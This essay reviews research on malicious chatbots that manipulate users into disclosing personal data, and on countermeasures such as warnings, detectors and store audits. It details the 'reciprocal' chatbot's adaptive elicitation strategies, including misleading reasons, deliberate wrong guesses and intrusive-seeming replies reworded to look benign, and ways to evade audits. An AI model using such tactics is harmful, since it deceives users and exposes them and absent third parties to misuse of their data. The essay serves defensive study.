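The reciprocal chatbot had the same instructions for every user. Zhang and colleagues, who ran their experiment in China in November 2024, built a chatbot that changed its approach during the conversation. Before each reply, a model read the exchange so far and estimated how willing the user was to disclose personal information and how precise their answers were. It then chose one of four strategies:

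- for a willing and precise user, moving gradually from a harmless topic to a sensitive one
- for an unwilling but precise user, making a wrong guess that invites correction
- for a willing but vague user, mentioning what other people do
- for an unwilling and vague user, giving a misleading reason to answer

A further step reworded replies to make them seem less intrusive. In one conversation, a student who kept getting distracted by an online game gave the chatbot a phone number in return for study reminders. In another, a user refused to share a work password because company policy forbade it, so the chatbot dropped the subject and went back to the user's task.

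The researchers also tested each strategy separately, and a version that picked among them at random. When the chatbots sought a particular kind of information, those with a strategy obtained it in 61.7% of conversations. The baseline chatbot, which had the same hidden aim and rewording step but no strategy, did so in 20.2%. Participants said afterwards that they had used genuine information, but the researchers did not check this because they wanted to protect participants' anonymity.

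Zhan and colleagues give a second baseline figure, 32.7%, when they compare individual strategies. The adaptive chatbot was the most successful of these, at 73.3%. The success rates for the six versions with a strategy average about 57%, which doesn't match the 61.7% in the first set of numbers. The researchers may have averaged the results in two different ways, but they do not explain the discrepancy. Strategies tripled the success rate in the first set, which is where the abstract's 205.4% increase comes from, but raised it by only about three quarters in the second. The larger figure needs an explanation before anyone relies on it.

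According to the abstract, users rated the attacking chatbot as more empathetic and trustworthy, but the ratings only partly support this. People rated the adaptive chatbot significantly higher than the baseline for trust, usability and satisfaction when the chatbots had no particular target. In the more worrying case, where the chatbots did have a target, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the versions. Because the baseline was malicious too, the experiment cannot show whether people would have trusted a benign chatbot more.

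Zhang and colleagues also conclude that users failed to detect the manipulation, but they too inferred this from ratings and comments. One participant believed the chatbot was asking people for more information so it could help them better. Another found it hard to refuse because the chatbot seemed so enthusiastic. Both knew it was asking for information, and at least the first saw the questions as part of the service.

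## Safeguards and how well they work

People in the trial answered the chatbot's questions even when they were suspicious, so pointing out those questions may not be enough to protect users. Zhan and colleagues recommend teaching users about the tactics, alerting them to what they are sharing, building tools that detect or block personal information, studying what models can infer, and auditing chatbot stores.

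Zhan and colleagues favour measures aimed at developers and other companies over leaving protection mainly to users. They cite bounded rationality, the idea that people have too little time and attention to weigh every option and outcome. Someone who wants advice about a job can't also work out what a stranger might do with their age, city and employer, and the unpredictable behaviour of LLMs makes this harder. The trial suggests another reason to focus on companies, because some participants revealed facts about friends and relatives, who were not in the conversation and could not protect themselves. However, most of the proposals depend on a user deciding whether to answer.

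### Teaching users the tactics

Zhan and colleagues want users to know, for example, that a chatbot can use a sympathetic tone to obtain sensitive information. Schools, consumer groups or chatbot companies could teach this, and would have to update the lessons as tactics change. Users would then need to recognise the tactic during a conversation and withhold the information.

A malicious reciprocal chatbot is difficult to recognize because ordinary chatbots are often sympathetic too, and advice to distrust any friendly chatbot would produce constant false alarms. Users could instead consider whether the chatbot needs each fact it asks for. That would probably work better against the direct chatbot than the reciprocal one, whose questions seemed relevant to participants.

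*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a briefing of this kind against a different sort of manipulation. The researchers asked 150 Americans to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot's help. At ten fixed points, the chatbot tried to steer the user with one of five techniques, such as flattery, favouring a brand or claiming human experiences, and the user then made a choice. In one case the chatbot praised a hotel that cost more and had lower Google ratings than the alternative. The researchers measured compliance, the share of these choices in which people went along with the chatbot.

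Zhan et al. divided participants into five groups of 30. One group had no protection, two read a briefing about the chatbots' techniques beforehand, and two saw warnings during the conversation.

| Protection | Compliance | p-value against no protection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | – |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 0.073 |
| Briefing and a writing exercise | 59.3% | 0.073 |
| Warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 0.004 |
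| Warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.147 |

Neither briefing had a significant effect. But with 30 people per group, the experiment was too small to show that briefings don't work. Compliance fell by about 12 percentage points in both groups, which would be useful if a larger experiment confirmed it.

There is less reason to hope that people will learn to spot manipulation as it happens. Participants could flag any message they found manipulative, but 80% flagged none of the manipulative messages. Participants overall flagged only 4% of the flattering messages and followed 77% of the suggestions that came after them. Flattery is probably the closest of the five techniques to the reciprocal chatbot's warmth. Participants flagged 14% of the false claims of human experience, but still followed the chatbot's suggestion 73% of the time.

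### Warnings during the conversation

A nudge is a notice or design cue meant to make people reconsider a choice without taking it away. Zhan and colleagues suggest nudges that alert users to the data a chatbot is collecting. The operator of a malicious chatbot has no reason to include them, so the warning would have to come from something the operator doesn't control, such as the user's browser.

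Poonsiriwong and colleagues built a prototype of such a tool. A cartoon dog sat beside the chat and barked when a separate model detected manipulation, and a short prompt then asked the user to think again. This is a just-in-time warning, which appears when software detects a risky turn in the conversation. The version that users could dismiss was the only protection that significantly reduced compliance. Half of the unprotected group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissible warnings.

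The researchers had predicted that a warning requiring a written reply would work best. It did not, but the two kinds of warning did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that requiring a reply made the warning less effective.

Some of the reduction may reflect general caution. The detector disagreed with the script on about one turn in five, mostly by raising an alarm where the researchers had planned no manipulation. In eight of the ten choices, resisting the chatbot meant turning down a suggestion, so a participant would have scored well if the alarms had made them wary of everything. The hotel result is harder to explain this way, because participants chose between two named hotels.

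It is uncertain whether such a detector would help against a chatbot that collects data. It looks for five techniques, none of which is asking for personal information. Its definition of false humanity covers a chatbot claiming to have feelings or memories of its own, but the reciprocal chatbot told stories about other people. The detector could well miss much of a reciprocal conversation.

Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, tested a browser extension that checks replies from ChatGPT and Claude for 14 kinds of problem, including requests for sensitive personal information. After each reply, the extension sends the exchange to another company's model for checking, then shows a coloured label under the reply. The user can click the label for an explanation. The extension can therefore flag a chatbot's question before the user answers it, but it can't take back anything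 the user has already sent.

Forty-five frequent chatbot users installed the extension for two weeks. It recorded problems silently in the first week and displayed them in the second. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 said the extension had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed little. Users challenged the chatbot, checked a claim or asked for a source after 8.7% of flagged replies in the first week and 10.8% in the second, which was not a significant difference. The study had no separate control group, so even a clear change could have had another cause.

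Users rated only 18 of the privacy warnings and found 8 of them helpful. Among all the warnings they rated, they found about two thirds helpful. The sample is small, but irrelevant warnings are a problem for a tool that flagged 44% of replies, because people soon learn to ignore them.

The absence of a warning can also mislead users. One participant said the extension made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". If the extension wrongly classified a reciprocal chatbot's questions as ordinary concern, the chatbot would seem safer than it would without the extension.

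Neither experiment measured how much people disclose to a chatbot built to collect data. The most useful next test would be to repeat the trial by Zhan and colleagues with a warning that users can dismiss, and again count the data points they disclose.

### Detecting and blocking personal information

Software can also check what the user writes. Zhan and colleagues propose tools that stop people from sharing personal information. Such a tool could run on the user's device and hold back a message until the user has removed or confirmed the sensitive parts. The researchers want such tools to consider the context, because a fact that is reasonable to share in one conversation may be risky in another.

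Zhan and colleagues recognise that a reciprocal chatbot makes detection difficult, since a supportive conversation can look like an appropriate place to disclose personal data. Suppose a user asks for help with insomnia and the chatbot asks who they live with. The answer seems relevant, and a detector that reads the conversation sees the same friendly text as the user. The important difference between an honest chatbot and a malicious one is what happens to the answer afterwards, which can't be determined from the text.

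Detection is also far from perfect even without an attacker. In *Automated Annotation of Privacy Information in User Interactions with Large Language Models* (2025), Zeng, Liu and colleagues collected about 250,000 messages that users had written to chatbots and had GPT-4o label the private phrases in them. They then used these labels to train and test models small enough to run on a user's own device. The best model correctly judged whether a message revealed anything private 87.6% of the time.

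Finding the exact words was harder. The researchers measured this with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged phrases that really are private) and recall (the share of private phrases that the software finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best model scored 74.3% at detecting private phrases. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss about a quarter of these phrases, and about a quarter of its warnings would be wrong. It scored only 44.7% at explaining what a phrase reveals. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the models are not yet good enough for a practical tool.

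A press release from one co-author's university, *Your AI chat may reveal more than you think* (University at Buffalo School of Management, 2026), is more optimistic. In it, Shaojie Tang says that small models on personal devices can, with the right training, detect privacy risks better than much larger cloud-based systems. The paper does report that a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 72 billion, but only the small model was trained specifically for the task. The comparison shows that training helps a great deal, but it provides little evidence about whether small models are good enough.

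Zeng and colleagues also assume that the chatbot company may be curious about its users but does not actively attack them. Detection is different with a malicious chatbot, because people often answer its questions with a single word, such as "Leeds" or "34", and a detector needs the question as well to identify what the answer reveals.

The usefulness of even a good detector depends on how people respond to its warnings. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) observed ten computer science students using a copy of ChatGPT to work through emails, contracts and similar documents. The researchers had planted sensitive details in these documents and did not say that the study was about privacy. In the first session, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy.

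In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain details, such as a name, address or social security number. The panel let the student delete each detail, replace it with a false one or make it less specific. Eight students used the panel to disguise at least some of the details it flagged.

By design, the panel did not flag other sensitive information, including health and financial details. Only one student looked for details it had missed. Four others noticed or suspected such details but did nothing about them. As with the browser extension, people seem to assume that whatever the software doesn't flag is safe, or at least that checking it isn't their job.

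This was a small study, and the students handled documents that the researchers had written, so it is unclear how they would treat their own data. One student was more careful with details that a task presented as the student's own, while another was happy to share them because they were "just my details".

Their reasons for sharing matter more for the reciprocal chatbot. Eight of the ten considered whether the chatbot needed a detail for the task, and they tended to share it if they thought it was needed. A reciprocal chatbot is good at making personal details seem necessary. A user who believes the chatbot needs details about their marriage to give good advice would probably click through the warning. Software that blocked the message outright would prevent this, but it would also hinder people seeking help from legitimate chatbots, and many would turn it off.

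### Why vague and false answers may not protect users

Some participants in the trial gave vague or made-up answers to protect themselves. Zhan and colleagues warn that this may give a false sense of security, because an LLM can infer facts from incomplete or partly inaccurate information, as Staab and colleagues had shown. Someone who gives a false name may still reveal where he lives by complaining about a local bus route. Zhan and colleagues call for academics and AI companies to do more research on what models can infer from such answers.

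*Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can prevent this kind of inference. The researchers showed 240 Americans short invented comments that each let a model infer one fact about the writer, such as age, income or place of birth. Participants were only slightly better than chance at judging which facts a model could infer. The researchers then told them the answer and asked them to rewrite the text to prevent the inference.

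Participants' rewrites succeeded only 28% of the time, even though they had been told exactly what to hide. Users talking to a malicious chatbot usually don't know what they need to hide. ChatGPT did better at the same task, while Rescriber, a tool for removing personal details, did worse.

Participants in the study by Wang and colleagues most often paraphrased the text, which was the least effective approach because rewording usually leaves the clue in place. Making the text more general or ambiguous worked better. This gives some support to what people in the trial did when they gave an age range or said they came from a small city. But Wang and colleagues tested single comments, and a chatbot can respond to a vague answer with another question.

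False answers still have some value. They fill the attacker's records with errors, and a made-up phone number can't lead a fraudster to the user. Zhan and colleagues note that researchers know little about how inaccurate data affects a model's inferences, so lying can't be ruled out as a safeguard.

### Auditing chatbot stores

Of the proposed safeguards, audits require the least from users. Zhan and colleagues want companies that host other people's chatbots to evaluate them rigorously and keep monitoring them. Besides OpenAI's store, they name Poe, FlowGPT and Character.AI as platforms where anyone could publish a chatbot with little more than a system prompt. FlowGPT offered the same models that were used in the trial.

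A store operator can read a chatbot's system prompt. The prompts in the trial would have been fairly easy to catch, because they gave the model a role such as detective and described its job as building a profile of the user. A careful attacker would avoid such language. A prompt for a supportive life coach who gets to know each client could lead a chatbot to ask many of the same questions, and an honest developer might write a very similar prompt.

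The operator can also examine a chatbot's links to outside services. It could ask why a recipe chatbot needs to send the user's age and employer to another company's server, and refuse to publish the chatbot if there is no good answer. This check seems the most promising against a reciprocal chatbot, because a friendly tone doesn't change where the data goes. But a life-coaching chatbot might have a plausible reason to store personal details, and the operator can't see what the outside service does with them later.

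Finally, the operator can run test conversations in which a model plays the user, and count how often the chatbot asks for personal information. The reciprocal chatbot asked for it roughly as often as the other malicious designs, so a count could expose it even though its users saw little risk. An attacker could respond by delaying the questions until late in a conversation or by changing the prompt after approval, so the operator would need to repeat the tests. Monitoring real conversations would catch more, but the operator would have to read users' private messages.

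Store operators have a mixed record. Zhan and colleagues cite 2024 research that found that third parties could collect conversations from custom GPTs, and that OpenAI struggled to enforce its privacy rules in the store. Plugins are now replacing custom GPTs, and OpenAI reviews them. It could make all three checks during that review, but the review requirement alone doesn't show that it does.

Store audits cannot cover a chatbot that an attacker runs on their own server, as the researchers did in the trial. The attacker can choose a model without safeguards, and Zhan and colleagues note that models of the size they used can run even on some phones. For people who use such a chatbot, the remaining technical protection is mostly software on their own device. The extension that Elangovan and colleagues tested would not currently help them, because it works only on the ChatGPT and Claude websites.
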